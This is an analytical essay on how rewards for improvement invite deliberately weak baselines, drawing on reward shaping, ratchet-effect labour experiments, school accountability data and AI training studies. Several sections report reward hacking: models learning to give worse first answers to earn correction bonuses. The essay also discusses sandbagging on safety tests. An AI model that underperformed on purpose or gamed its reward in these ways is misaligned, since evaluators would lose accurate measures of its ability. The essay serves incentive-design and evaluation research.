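The bonuses telescope, just as the agency's payments did. If the potential at the end is zero, their discounted total is minus the potential of the starting situation. That total is the same for every policy, so the bonuses can't make a worse policy look better than a good one. They only help the agent find the good one sooner. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the basic result to work by Porteus in 1975. They add that Ng and colleagues proved a partial converse, that under certain assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward preserves the best policies.

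The theorem gives improvement metrics only limited support. The progress bonuses don't change which policy is best, so the incentive comes entirely from the original reward for reaching the goal. A safety scheme built this way would still reward the level of safety and use progress payments as a guide or an early instalment. The agent in the theorem also can't choose its starting situation, whereas a developer may be able to choose its baseline.

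Each step must also start where the last one ended. Suppose a developer finishes the year at 90, and the agency then switches to a harder test on which the same model scores 80. If the agency measures next year's improvement from 80, it can end up paying the developer twice for the same ten points. To preserve the cancellation, the agency would have to score last year's model on the new test and correct the earlier payment.

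Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded progress in a case where the AI did control its starting point. They had a language model answer a problem twice and gave 1 point for each correct answer. The second answer also earned a bonus of α times its improvement over the first, with α set to 10. If training also credits the first answer with later rewards, discounted by a factor δ, and the second answer is equally good either way, getting the first answer right is worth 1 − δα points. With α = 10, that is negative for any δ above 0.1, so the model would do better to get the first answer wrong on purpose. In a trial with δ = 0.8, α was only 1, so a correct first answer was still worth 0.2 points, and the model learned to give its best answer first and barely change it.

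For their main results, Kumar and colleagues set δ to zero, so the first answer received credit only for its own correctness. In an earlier stage of training, they also penalised first answers that drifted from the original model's. On a set of mathematics problems, first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and second-answer accuracy reached 64.4%. The progress reward did not visibly weaken first answers, because they earned no credit for later improvement.

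### Paying for gains without charging for losses

The cancellation also fails if the scheme rewards progress but ignores setbacks. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, earning more reward with each circle.

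In a small example from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a move in the right direction earns an extra 3. Moving forward and then back earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that repeats this for long enough scores more than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move in the wrong direction, the round trip loses 2 points and the agent has no reason to repeat it.

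A developer could cycle in the same way. If the agency pays for rises and ignores falls, a developer whose model alternates between 90 and 95 safe responses per 100 earns $50,000 every second year with no lasting gain in safety. Chance variation in scores can also trigger payments without any intent by the developer. On a 200-prompt test, a model with a constant failure rate of 10% will show random rises that average about 1.2 points a year when falls count as zero, so at $10,000 a point the agency would pay about $12,000 a year.

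Charging for declines is harder with companies than with simulated cyclists. A developer can leave the scheme after a bad year, go out of business, or launch its next model under a new name with a new baseline. Each of these ends the running total of payments and charges before the payer can recover the earlier payments.

### Choosing the baseline afterwards

A developer that can pick its baseline after seeing the results can benefit from a weak start without planning one. Suppose its last five models scored 88, 84, 79, 86 and 90. The newest is 2 points better than the first and 4 points better than its predecessor, but 11 points better than the worst. By choosing the worst as its baseline, the developer claims credit for recovering from a decline and leaves out the decline. In general, the extra credit is the difference between the baseline the evaluator would have used and the lowest past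 result.

Being able to choose its baseline benefits a developer even if its models have not changed, as the example of the ten identical models showed. It also makes deliberate manipulation easier, because the developer needs only one bad result in its history to get a low baseline and can look good on every other test. One poor score from an obscure early version would do little harm to its reputation with customers.

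A developer may also be able to choose the kind of baseline. It could compare its model with the model's predecessor in one release, with a rival in the next and with an unprotected version of the same model after that, picking whichever gives the largest improvement. An evaluator can prevent this by naming the baseline in advance, but if the baseline test hasn't happened yet, the developer then knows which test it would benefit from doing badly on.

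### Promotion and relegation

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) uses a formal model to examine whether a scheme can make honest improvement a better strategy than gaming. An agent moves through a series of test levels, and higher levels bring a larger reward in every round. A score above the next level's threshold earns promotion, a score below the current level's threshold brings relegation, and any score in between leaves the agent where it is. The agent can raise its score through real improvement or through gaming. Gaming raises the score just as much with less effort but doesn't make the agent any better.

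If there were only one test, the agent would always game. Over many rounds, real improvement has an advantage because part of it lasts. Suppose a share ρ of a skill survives to the next round. A unit of real improvement now means the agent needs ρ fewer units next round, so its long-run cost is only (1 − δρ) times its immediate cost, where δ is the agent's discount factor. Huang and colleagues prove that if even this reduced cost is higher than the cost of gaming, no choice of thresholds can produce honest effort. With δ and ρ both at 0.8, gaming has to cost at least 36% as much as honest work for any thresholds to succeed.

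In the model, a stronger guarantee requires each promotion to bring a *leg-up*, a boost to real ability such as the extra attention that a successful student gets from teachers. Evenly spaced thresholds can then lead an agent to any height by honest effort alone, provided that the reward for each level is large enough relative to the leg-up and gaming costs at least about 48% as much as honest work (again with δ and ρ at 0.8). Thresholds that are too close together fail because the leg-up carries the agent upwards without work. If they are too far apart, the agent has to keep working just to hold its place. Without any leg-up, honest effort can take the agent only to a limited height.

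When gaming was easier than this, one simulated agent gamed its way up all five levels in four rounds. It then repeatedly let itself drop a level and gamed its way back, like the circling bicycle, until the accumulated leg-up made one honest effort worthwhile.

The design is also easy to get wrong. In one set of simulations, the best ladder produced no gaming when the designer knew the agents' characteristics exactly. If the designer overestimated by 10% how much skill agents retained, the agents eventually put all their effort into gaming. Overestimating their patience by 30% had the same result. Underestimating either did little damage, so Huang and colleagues recommend cautious assumptions. A regulator would have trouble estimating these quantities for AI developers even roughly.

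Foresight causes the ratchet effect, because a patient agent cares about tomorrow's harder target, but on the ladder it makes honest work worthwhile, because a patient agent values a lasting skill. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) finds that agents who consider only the next reward always choose gaming when it takes less effort, but that small steps between thresholds can make never gaming more rewarding in the long run than never improving. The ladder can use foresight this way because it rewards an agent's current level, measured against thresholds that don't depend on the agent's past results, so starting lower earns nothing extra. It is a series of level metrics that gives weak starters a target within reach.

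### When a weak start pays

A developer thinking of lowering its baseline can compare the later gain with the immediate risks. Taking d points off the baseline pays if

b × d × D > cost of looking bad + chance of detection × penalty

where D adds up the discount factors for the years in which the baseline counts. With $10,000 a point, ten points off and one payment a year later, the left side is $90,000. If the poor result costs $60,000 in lost sales, and an audit has a 10% chance of leading to a $500,000 fine, the right side is $110,000 and the developer should be honest. If the chance of detection falls to 4%, the right side is $80,000 and cheating pays. With a frozen baseline that counts for three years, the gain is about $244,000, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 37% to deter it.

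The calculation matters only if the developer can control its baseline score. A developer can't do that if an outside body ran the baseline test on a product already in public use, or if the agency announced the scheme after the test. Announcing the scheme afterwards works only once, because developers will then expect later tests to become baselines too.

Deliberately starting weak also requires looking ahead. A manager who will leave before the bonus arrives gains nothing from a low baseline. CCU's salespeople had years to learn how their goals worked, and Bojilov and colleagues found no sign that the salespeople's response varied with education. Whether an AI model in training looks ahead depends partly on whether training credits early actions with later rewards, as Kumar and colleagues' choice of δ illustrates.

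Developers differ greatly in how much they lose by looking bad. A company that sells its model to hospitals could lose contracts over a poor published score, while a start-up with no customers, or a developer whose baseline test is private, may lose nothing. Competition can increase the loss. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in an experimental labour market without competition, and almost none with competition, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. A worker who can move to another employer has a reason to show their ability. Similarly, a developer with several buyers looking for safe models would lose business by hiding how safe its model is.

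Audits work better against some kinds of weak start than others. An auditor may find a filter that somebody switched off. The auditor has less to find when a developer responds to rising targets by doing less safety work, which is the ordinary ratchet effect, because there is no hidden filter and the model really is as unsafe as the test shows.

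## Controlled experiments with workers and with AI models

An employer who sees low output usually can't tell whether the worker is slow or holding back. Experimenters can, because they either assign each participant an ability or measure what people produce when they have no reason to hold back.

### Workers whose output affects their later pay

Charness and colleagues, who found almost no ratchet effect under competition, assigned each worker high or low ability, which the firm couldn't see. Workers chose high or low output in each of two periods, and the firm in effect charged them a high or low rent for the job. A skilled worker who produced a lot in the first period therefore gave the firm a reason to charge more in the second. Without competition, a substantial number of skilled workers chose low output at first to avoid the higher rent, according to Cardella and Depew's summary of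 the results in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016).

Those participants picked their output from two options and did no actual work. Cardella and Depew recruited people at Texas Tech University to do a real task for two periods and paid them a piece rate, a fixed amount per unit. They varied what could happen to the piece rate in the second period.

| Piece rate in the second period | Output in the first period |
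|---|---|
| Stays the same | Full output |
| Falls if the worker's own first-period output is too high | Significant holding back |
| Falls if the group's combined output is too high, and members can't communicate | Very little holding back |
| Falls if the group's combined output is too high, and members can talk before starting | Holding back returns |

Cardella and Depew used output in the constant-rate condition to estimate how much people could produce, and compared the other conditions with it. Because each condition had different participants, the comparison can show that people held back on average but not which ones did.

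An invented example shows why group evaluation made such a difference. A worker can make 100 items per period at 10 cents each, but the rate will fall to 5 cents in the second period if the worker makes more than 80 in the first. Making 20 fewer items loses the worker $2 in the first period and saves $5 in the second. Now suppose the rate falls only if four such workers together make more than 320 items in the first period. If only one worker cuts back by 20, that worker loses $2 and the rate still falls. Cutting back is worthwhile only if the others do it too, and each worker would prefer the others to take the loss. If they can talk beforehand, they can agree to share it.

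An AI regulator could use the same idea by basing next year's target on the average result of all developers, so that each developer's own result had little effect on its target. But there are few leading developers, and they already meet in bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, so they would coordinate more easily than strangers in a laboratory who can't speak to each other.

Holding back also made Cardella and Depew's participants less productive later, probably because they had practised less. A developer that postponed safety work to keep its baseline low could likewise find its staff less productive later, because they would have less experience. The loss would be much smaller if the developer had already finished a filter and only left it switched off.

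The closest parallel to a baseline test is a field experiment that Bellemare and Shearer ran at a tree-planting company, described by Cardella and Depew. Employees doing their usual job worked through a trial period before the company set their future piece rate. If they planted few enough trees in the trial, they could receive a higher rate afterwards. They planted less in the trial than in a comparison period when low output could not raise their later rate.

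Not every experiment has produced a ratchet effect. In a 1998 study by Chaudhuri, most participants showed straight away how productive they were. The participants who set the quotas seldom raised them after seeing high output, so the others had little to gain from hiding their productivity. But in 1999, Cooper and colleagues found significant holding back among participants who included students and managers of Chinese firms.

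The laboratory results can't show how common it is for employees to hold back in companies. The experiments had two periods and an announced rule, so participants could easily see the later penalty for high output. A company's rule may be vague or hidden in a complicated formula, and employees who don't notice it won't respond to it.

### A vision model that learned to start badly

Workers hold back only if they foresee the pay cut, but an AI model can learn to hold back during training without foreseeing a penalty, because the training method samples many outputs and reinforces the ones that score well.

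Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find parts of objects in pictures, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a box around the part, generates a critique of that box and then gives a final box, which may be the same as the first. The main measure of accuracy is overlap, which is the area that the model's answer shares with the correct region, divided by the total area the two cover together. It runs from 0 for a complete miss to 1 for a perfect match.

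The model produced four outputs for each request. The training method compared each output's reward with the average of the four and made the above-average outputs more likely. The first box and the final box were parts of the same output, so they shared one reward.

Suppose all four outputs end with an overlap of 0.8 but begin at 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Their gains are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, with an average of 0.35. If the gain is the only difference between their rewards, training will reinforce the two outputs with the worst first boxes. Over hundreds of steps, this can teach a model to start badly even if it never forms a plan to do so.

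Mehrab and colleagues guarded against this with an outside baseline. Before training, they ran SAM3, a separate model that outlines whatever a short phrase names, on every training picture and stored its scores. The bonus for improvement was then

bonus = max(0, final − max(first, baseline))

where each term is a measure of overlap. The final box had to beat the better of the model's own first box and SAM3's answer. Because the reward counted overlap double, they also doubled SAM3's score to keep the two on the same scale. The model also earned a separate reward for an accurate first box.

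They tested the design with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. Without SAM3's score, the bonus became max(0, final − first), and the overlap of the first box rose for a while and then collapsed towards zero. With the complete formula, the overlap stayed stable throughout training.

Mehrab and colleagues explain the collapse as the model learning to give deliberately poor first answers to increase its bonus. They say that they removed the outside baseline, but not whether they kept the separate reward for the first box. Whether their explanation fits depends on that reward, as this example shows for a final overlap of 0.8 and an outside baseline of 0.6.

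| What the model earns | Total if the first overlap is 0.7 | Total if the first overlap is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final + gain over first | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| First + final + gain over first | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Final + gain over the better of first and baseline | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First + final + gain over the better of first and baseline | 1.6 | 1.1 |

If the ablation removed both protections, a poor first answer increased the total reward, as in the top row. If the reward for the first answer remained, it exactly cancelled the bonus lost by starting well. The model then earned the same total whether it started well or badly, so these terms did nothing to stop the first answer from getting worse. The collapse would then look more like drift than a response to an incentive. In both cases, the first score no longer measured what the model could do.

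The bottom two rows show why the repair needs both parts. The outside baseline limits how much a model can gain by starting badly, but a small gain remains unless the first answer is also rewarded separately. With both parts, a first answer below the baseline lowers the model's reward without increasing its bonus. Above the baseline, a better first answer does not change the total reward. The outside baseline had no effect when SAM3 found nothing in a picture, because SAM3's score was then zero and the model was again compared only with its own first answer.

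An outside baseline puts models that start out weak at a disadvantage. SAM3 set a high baseline, with an average overlap of 71% on one set of test pictures, compared with 76% for the finished model. Against a baseline of 0.6, a model that moves from 0.2 to 0.5 earns no bonus, even though it improved more than one that moves from 0.7 to 0.8. The weaker model still benefits from the direct reward for a better final answer. Mehrab and colleagues suggest using a fixed, lower number instead, but they did not test it.

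In the successful version, the gain between answers gradually disappeared during training. Early on, the model revised often and usually for the better, but later its first answers were so good that it rarely changed them. The finished model reached an average overlap of 75.4% with a single answer and 75.6% with the full procedure. Training without the self-correction steps gave 74.0%, so those steps did help, but by the end their benefit was already present in the first answer. An evaluator who ranked versions of this model by improvement between answers would have preferred an early, less accurate one.

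### Bonuses for correcting a wrong answer

Kumar and colleagues had used a similar bonus in 2024 without a collapse. In their two-attempt method, which they called SCoRe, let r1 and r2 be 1 for a correct first or second attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If training added up the rewards for both attempts and the bonus α(r2 − r1), the total would be

r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 − α)r1 + (1 + α)r2

As in the earlier calculation with discounting, a large α makes the weight on the first attempt negative. With α = 10, the four possible outcomes would earn these totals:

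| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Correct | Correct | 2 |
| Wrong | Correct | 11 |
| Correct | Wrong | −9 |

A model that could answer correctly on the first attempt would receive more than five times as much reward by giving the correct answer only on the second. The training method SCoRe avoided this by rewarding the first attempt only for its own correctness and by penalising drift from the original model's behaviour. In the opening stage of training on mathematics problems, the drift penalty on first attempts was ten times as strong as the general penalty that applied throughout training.

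SCoRe includes the bonus to counter the opposite problem, in which models trained without special measures learned to give their best answer immediately and then leave it alone. The untrained model did worse still, changing 15.8% of all answers from right to wrong on its second attempt. After training with SCoRe, it changed only 1.4% in this way.

Removing the bonus left first-attempt accuracy at 60.0% and reduced second-attempt accuracy from 64.4% to 62.6%. The bonus therefore seems to have helped the second attempt without weakening the first, although the 1.8-point difference is only nine of the 500 test problems. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model for a single attempt, its accuracy was 61.8%. Training for a second attempt may therefore have lowered first-attempt accuracy slightly, but it did not cause a collapse like the one Mehrab and colleagues saw.

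On the HumanEval coding test, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The fall amounts to two problems out of 164, so chance could easily explain it. But judging progress only by the gain between attempts would overstate it, because that gain grew by 9.2 points, from 3.0 to 12.2, while the accuracy of the final answers improved by 7.9 points.

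Comparing SCoRe with the vision model suggests that a progress bonus does the most damage when it also counts toward the first answer's reward. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two projects used different models, tasks and training methods. A later replication provides some support. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) retrained two other language models with SCoRe, keeping α at 10 and giving each attempt its own reward. Averaged over nine benchmarks, both models' first answers were more accurate than before training.

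### A test for sacrificed first answers

Abbasloo and Cheng, of Microsoft Research, were mainly studying whether a model can defend a correct answer and give up a wrong one. In their training method, the model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges whether the opposing answer is correct and then commits to a final answer. They recognised that rewarding a model for correcting mistakes could teach it to make them on purpose, and they report that this had happened in their codebase.

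The chosen reward gives one point for a correct first answer, one for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling on the objection. It deducts half a point if the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one, or if it rejects a correct objection and ends up wrong. The final answer counts double when both the first answer and the objection were wrong, because the model then has to find a new solution.

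A model can break even by making a deliberate mistake to trigger that doubling, but it can't earn more. A model that is right both times earns two points, plus any credit for its ruling. One that starts with a mistake, raises a mistaken objection and then finds the right answer loses the point for the first answer but gains one from the doubling, so it also earns two. A deliberate mistake is also risky for a model that doesn't already know the answer. In later tests, one trained model recovered from two wrong answers only 4.3% of the time.

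To check for the exploit, Abbasloo and Cheng compared the accuracy of first answers before and after training. Over nine benchmarks, the average rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Other training methods produced similar first answers, so the result isn't evidence that their method is better at teaching models to answer questions. It does show that the models' later gains didn't come from giving worse first answers than before training.

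On a separate set of 327 questions, with 17 sources of objections, Qwen3-8B's final accuracy under challenge rose by 12.3 points. About 1.3 points came from a more favourable mix of cases, mainly because its first answers were better. The other 11.1 came from better decisions in the same kinds of case. If the model had been giving worse first answers to leave more room for improvement, the mix should have become less favourable.

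This improvement was genuine, but Qwen3-8B also became worse at accepting corrections. When the model was right and the objection wrong, it ended with the correct answer 89% of the time after training, up from 53%. When the model was wrong and the objection right, the figure fell from 84% to 53%. A single improvement score of 12.3 points would not show this decline, which could matter more than the gain to someone who relies on correcting the model.

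### Weak references in tests of code speed

A weak baseline can inflate results even when nobody has an incentive to make it weak. In some coding benchmarks, a model is asked to write a faster version of a program and is scored on the speed-up, which is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. If the reference takes 200 milliseconds and the model's version takes 10, the speed-up is 20. If a specialist then tunes the reference to run in 20 milliseconds, the same model-written code has a speed-up of 2.

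A stronger reference can also change which model ranks first. Suppose models P and Q each rewrite two programs. P's versions take 10 and 24 milliseconds, and Q's take 20 and 8. The reference for the first program is either the untuned or the tuned version, and the reference for the second takes 24 milliseconds in both cases.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-ups with the untuned reference | 20 and 1 | 10 and 3 |
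| Ordinary average | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| Speed-ups with the tuned reference | 2 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Ordinary average | 1.5 | 2 |

P has the higher ordinary average with the untuned reference, because that average gives most weight to the program with the most room for improvement, but Q has the higher average with the tuned reference. An evaluator can prevent this reversal by using the *geometric mean*, which for two speed-ups is the square root of their product. The geometric means are 4.5 for P and 5.5 for Q with the untuned reference, and 1.4 and 1.7 with the tuned one. Changing a reference multiplies both models' geometric means by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

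Even with the geometric mean, the size of the speed-up depends on the references. Q looks more than five times as fast as one set of references and less than twice as fast as the other. The number of programs a model has made faster also depends on the references, since Q beats both before the tuning and only one afterwards. Anyone reading a large speed-up therefore needs to know how much effort went into the reference, unless the benchmark measures the code against the limits of the hardware instead.

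Safety scores can have the same weakness. If a developer reports that its model produces a tenth as many harmful responses as a reference model, the difference may come from good safety work or from a reference model that nobody tried to make safe.

### From training rewards to safety tests

In the experiment with the vision model, the model gave both answers in the same output, so rewarding a gain could reinforce the poor first answer that made the gain possible. A safety baseline and a later retest are usually months apart and often involve different models. Training of the earlier model has normally finished before the retest, so the improvement can't reinforce the earlier failure in the same way. The same problem would arise if a developer ran both tests within one training run and rewarded the difference.

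Otherwise, a deliberately weak baseline requires foresight. A developer's staff could plan one, as the tree planters did when they slowed down during the trial. A model could also produce one if it recognised a test and acted on what it expected to follow from the result. None of the training experiments above tested either possibility. They show that optimisation can find a loophole in a reward for improvement, but they don't estimate how often developers, or finished models facing safety tests, would use one.

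AI models can deliberately underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging, and evaluators can't reliably detect it. Much of the concern about sandbagging involves tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score makes a model look safer than it is. To create a weak safety baseline, a model would instead have to look more dangerous at first. That could delay its release or lead its developer to retrain it, so the strategy would make sense only if the expected benefit of the later improvement outweighed those risks.

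Mehrab and colleagues could see the collapse because they knew the correct answers and had recorded the first score throughout training, which showed that the model had previously done better. An outside evaluator with only one baseline result has no earlier peak to compare it with.

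## School records: value-added models, mean reversion and lowered starting scores

School authorities hold years of results for thousands of schools, and many authorities have paid bonuses or imposed sanctions based on changes in those results. Researchers have used the records to estimate how much of the measured improvement was due to chance, and to look for schools that held back their performance at the start or recorded low starting scores when they stood to benefit.

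### How a value-added model works

Whereas the yearly change in a school's average compares different classes of children, a value-added model uses each pupil's own earlier scores. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, set out a model for teachers that in simplified form reads

pupil's score = β × earlier score + teacher's effect + class effect + pupil's error

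The weight β is how much one more point on the earlier test adds to the predicted score. The full equation also weights other facts about the pupil, the class and the school. The class effect covers one-off events that affect the whole class.

Chetty and colleagues estimate a teacher's effect in three steps. First, they estimate β by comparing pupils who had the same teacher, so that they don't mistake good teaching for a good intake. Second, they subtract each pupil's predicted score from the actual one and average the differences over the class. Third, they forecast the teacher's effect in a given year from the averages of that teacher's classes in other years. They leave out the year itself because the same luck would otherwise affect both the rating and the results used to check it.

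A school's average score can rise while its value-added falls. In a hypothetical school, the fourth-grade average rises from 250 to 256, but this year's class had scored 8 points higher in third grade than last year's class had. If β is 0.8, the model predicts a rise of 6.4 points, so the school's value-added falls by 0.4 points.

Subtracting the earlier score outright, as a raw gain does, amounts to setting β to 1. An estimated β is usually lower, partly because of regression to the mean, so a teacher receives less credit for a rebound. (Pay-for-percentile schemes, which compare pupils only with others who started at the same level, serve a similar purpose.)

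An evaluator could build the same kind of model for AI, predicting each new model's safety score from its computing power and its predecessor's score. The weights on these two predictors would be hard to estimate, because a leading AI developer may release only a few major models a year, while Chetty and colleagues had more than 18 million test results from over 2.5 million pupils.

### Do value-added scores measure teaching?

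A value-added model gives wrong estimates if principals assign pupils to teachers on the basis of something the model leaves out. Jesse Rothstein tested for this in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010) by using three common models to estimate how much fifth-grade teachers affected what their pupils had learned in fourth grade. The true effect is zero because the teachers had not yet taught those pupils, but the models showed large effects in data from North Carolina. Pupils with similar past gains must therefore have ended up in the same classes. If a principal gives one teacher the pupils who had a surprisingly good fourth-grade year, for example, some of them will fall back by chance and that teacher will look weak.

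Chetty and colleagues reproduced the grouping that Rothstein had found and asked how much it biased teachers' ratings. They defined *forecast bias* in terms of a hypothetical school that assigns pupils to teachers at random. If teachers rated one point higher raise scores there by one point on average, the forecast bias is zero, and if they raise scores by only 0.9 points, it is 10%. Real schools rarely assign pupils at random, so Chetty and colleagues used staff turnover. If the forecast bias is zero, then when a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next fourth-grade class should do worse by the amount that the ratings predict.

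Chetty and colleagues found that the predictions were close, with an estimated forecast bias of 2.6%, which was not distinguishable from zero and had an upper limit of 9.1%. A simpler model that used only pupils' own earlier scores had an estimated bias of 5%, and models that ignored earlier scores had a bias of more than 40%. A companion study by the same economists found that value-added scores were also useful proxies for teachers' long-term effects on pupils' lives. Rothstein's 2010 article had found at best a weak relation between the scores and these effects.

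Rothstein (2017) reopened the argument in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproducing the results of both studies with data from North Carolina but rejecting staff turnover as a natural experiment because it coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils were. After adjusting for this, Rothstein found moderate bias, with a variance perhaps 10% to 35% as large as that of teachers' true effects. Forecast bias is measured on a different scale, so the 35% is not directly comparable with the 2.6%. In a reply with the same main title, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argued that Rothstein's way of filling in missing data introduced bias, and that Rothstein's check on staff turnover would also reject valid research designs.

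The dispute is about how much bias remains once a model includes earlier scores. It doesn't justify comparing raw averages, which were far more biased in the study by Chetty and colleagues. But even an accurate value-added model may stop working when people's pay depends on it. Chetty and colleagues warn that high stakes could change teachers' behaviour and make the scores less informative.

### How much of a school's improvement was chance

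Even an unbiased score can be mostly noise. When Kane and Staiger studied school ratings, the median American elementary school had only 69 pupils in each grade, so a few unusually able or disruptive children could move the average. For a school of that size, the 95% confidence interval around its average score ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools.

Kane and Staiger concluded that 74% of the variance in yearly changes in a North Carolina school's fourth-grade maths average was transitory. Successive changes had a correlation of −0.37, compared with the −0.5 that pure noise would give. For yearly changes in the average gain pupils made between third and fourth grade, the correlation was −0.45 and the transitory share was 90%.

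Those percentages are for changes from one year to the next. Kane and Staiger also estimated how much of the difference between schools in a single year did not persist.

| Measure of fourth-grade performance | Transitory share, smallest fifth of schools | Transitory share, largest fifth of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain by the same pupils | 56% | 34% |
| Change in the average from one class to the next | More than 80% | More than 60% |

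The average score is the most stable measure, though partly because a school's intake changes little from year to year. Gains also partly reflect intake, since in North Carolina children of better-educated parents both started with higher scores and gained more each year.

Prizes for the greatest improvement mostly went to the schools with the noisiest scores. From 1997, North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest average gains each year. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools made the list at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. Small schools were no better on average, but their gains varied more. The state also sent assistance teams to schools with poor results, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40%.

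A league table of the most improved AI models would similarly favour developers whose models were tested on the fewest prompts. Kane and Staiger suggest giving separate prizes to schools of different sizes, or setting a threshold near the middle of the range, where luck matters less. For AI, an evaluator can instead give every model the same large number of prompts.

Noise can also make a reasonable-sounding rule nearly impossible to satisfy. Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal school accountability law of 2001, would have penalised any school that failed to improve in both maths and reading every year. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of North Carolina pupils who were proficient in maths rose from 55% to 70%, and reading improved as well. Yet fewer than 2% of the state's schools improved in both subjects in all five years, so the rest would have faced sanctions. Congress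 rewrote the rule after a similar analysis.

To win an award in California, a school had to improve overall and also within each sizeable ethnic or low-income group. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, diverse schools improved slightly more than schools with a single group but were only a little more than half as likely to win an award. Kane and Staiger compare the rule to making a school toss a coin for each group and win every toss.

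A safety scheme that required improvement in every category of harm would have this fault. Suppose a developer has made enough progress to have an 80% chance of scoring better in each of ten categories, and the errors are independent. Its chance of improving in all ten is only about 11%. A rival that progressed at the same rate but was tested in three categories would have a 51% chance of passing.

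Averaging scores over several years helps. Kane and Staiger forecast schools' future results from a weighted average of past scores and explained more than twice as much of the variation as they could with a single year's scores. A simple average achieved more than half of that gain in most cases. A developer can replace an AI model within months, so evaluators may not have several years of results to average, but they can repeat the baseline test many times before the model is replaced.

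### Chile's P-900 programme

In 1990, Chile's government began giving extra help to about 900 of the country's lowest-scoring schools. The programme, P-900, paid for building repairs, textbooks and classroom libraries, and later for teacher training and after-school tutoring. Officials chose schools mainly by their average fourth-grade scores in 1988, with a separate cut-off for each of 13 regions.

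Evaluators usually judge such a programme by comparing the chosen schools' gains with those of other schools. Between 1988 and 1992, language scores rose by an average of 16.2 points in P-900 schools and 10.1 points elsewhere, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation of schools' gains. Chay and colleagues found that comparisons of this kind, across both subjects and two periods, produced estimated effects for P-900 of between 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations.

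They then applied the same method to an imaginary programme. Using test scores from 1984, they labelled the lowest-scoring fifth of schools "treated" and measured how much those schools had gained by 1988. The imaginary programme appeared to raise maths scores by 3.5 points, almost exactly the effect the comparison found for the real programme between 1988 and 1992.

The timing of the scores also suggested mean reversion. P-900 schools were about 10 points behind the others in 1984, 14 points behind in 1988, when officials selected them, and 10 points behind again in 1990. Many of them probably had an unlucky year in 1988 and then recovered.

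Chay and colleagues separated the programme's effect from the rebound with a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. Schools that scored just below their region's cut-off in 1988 were nearly identical to those just above it. Both groups should have had similar luck and a similar rebound, but only the lower-scoring schools received help. If gains jump at the cut-off, the programme is the likely cause.

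No jump had appeared by 1990, but by 1992 there was one of about 2 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. Regional officials had removed some eligible schools, many of them small or remote, from the programme, so Chay and colleagues concentrated on larger urban schools, where the cut-off predicted participation well. They also compared schools with the same 1988 score in different regions. A score just above 50, for example, was low enough to qualify in five regions but too high in the other eight. These comparisons were less precise but gave broadly similar results.

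P-900 therefore seems to have worked, but less well than its admirers believed. It may have shown no effect by 1990 only because one year was too short, especially since the training and tutoring expanded later. Chay and colleagues could not tell whether the later gain came from the extra resources, greater effort by teachers or practice for the test.

A regulator that sent help or auditors to the AI developers with the worst safety scores would also have trouble telling the effect of its intervention from mean reversion. It couldn't copy the regression discontinuity design, which needs many cases near the cut-off, but it could copy the imaginary programme by checking how much the worst-scoring models improved in earlier rounds of the same test, without any intervention. If they improved just as much, the regulator would have little reason to credit its intervention.

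### Schools that held back before setting their own targets

The rebound in Chile required no manipulation, but North Carolina's bonus scheme, which began in the 1996–97 school year, gave schools a reason to hold down some scores. All the teachers at a school received a bonus if its pupils beat a growth target, which depended on the same pupils' scores in the previous year. A strong fourth-grade result therefore raised the school's target for fifth grade.

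Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, tested for the ratchet effect in these records by comparing the state's schools that end at fifth grade with those that continue to eighth. When a school ends at fifth grade, high scores in that grade lead to a harder target for the middle school its pupils move to. In a school that continues to eighth grade, the same teachers and principal have to meet that target. If schools respond to the ratchet, fifth-grade scores should rise more in the schools that end at fifth grade.

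Schools that run to eighth grade are mostly rural and differ from the other type in further ways, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. Macartney instead compared how much each type improved after the scheme began, then subtracted the same comparison for fourth grade, where both types still had a later target to consider. The subtraction allows for other trends that affected one type more than the other. The March 2015 manuscript of the article gives these results after adjustment for pupils, schools and teachers' licence-test scores.

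| Rise in average score after the scheme began | Schools ending at fifth grade | Schools ending at eighth grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |
| Fourth grade | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |
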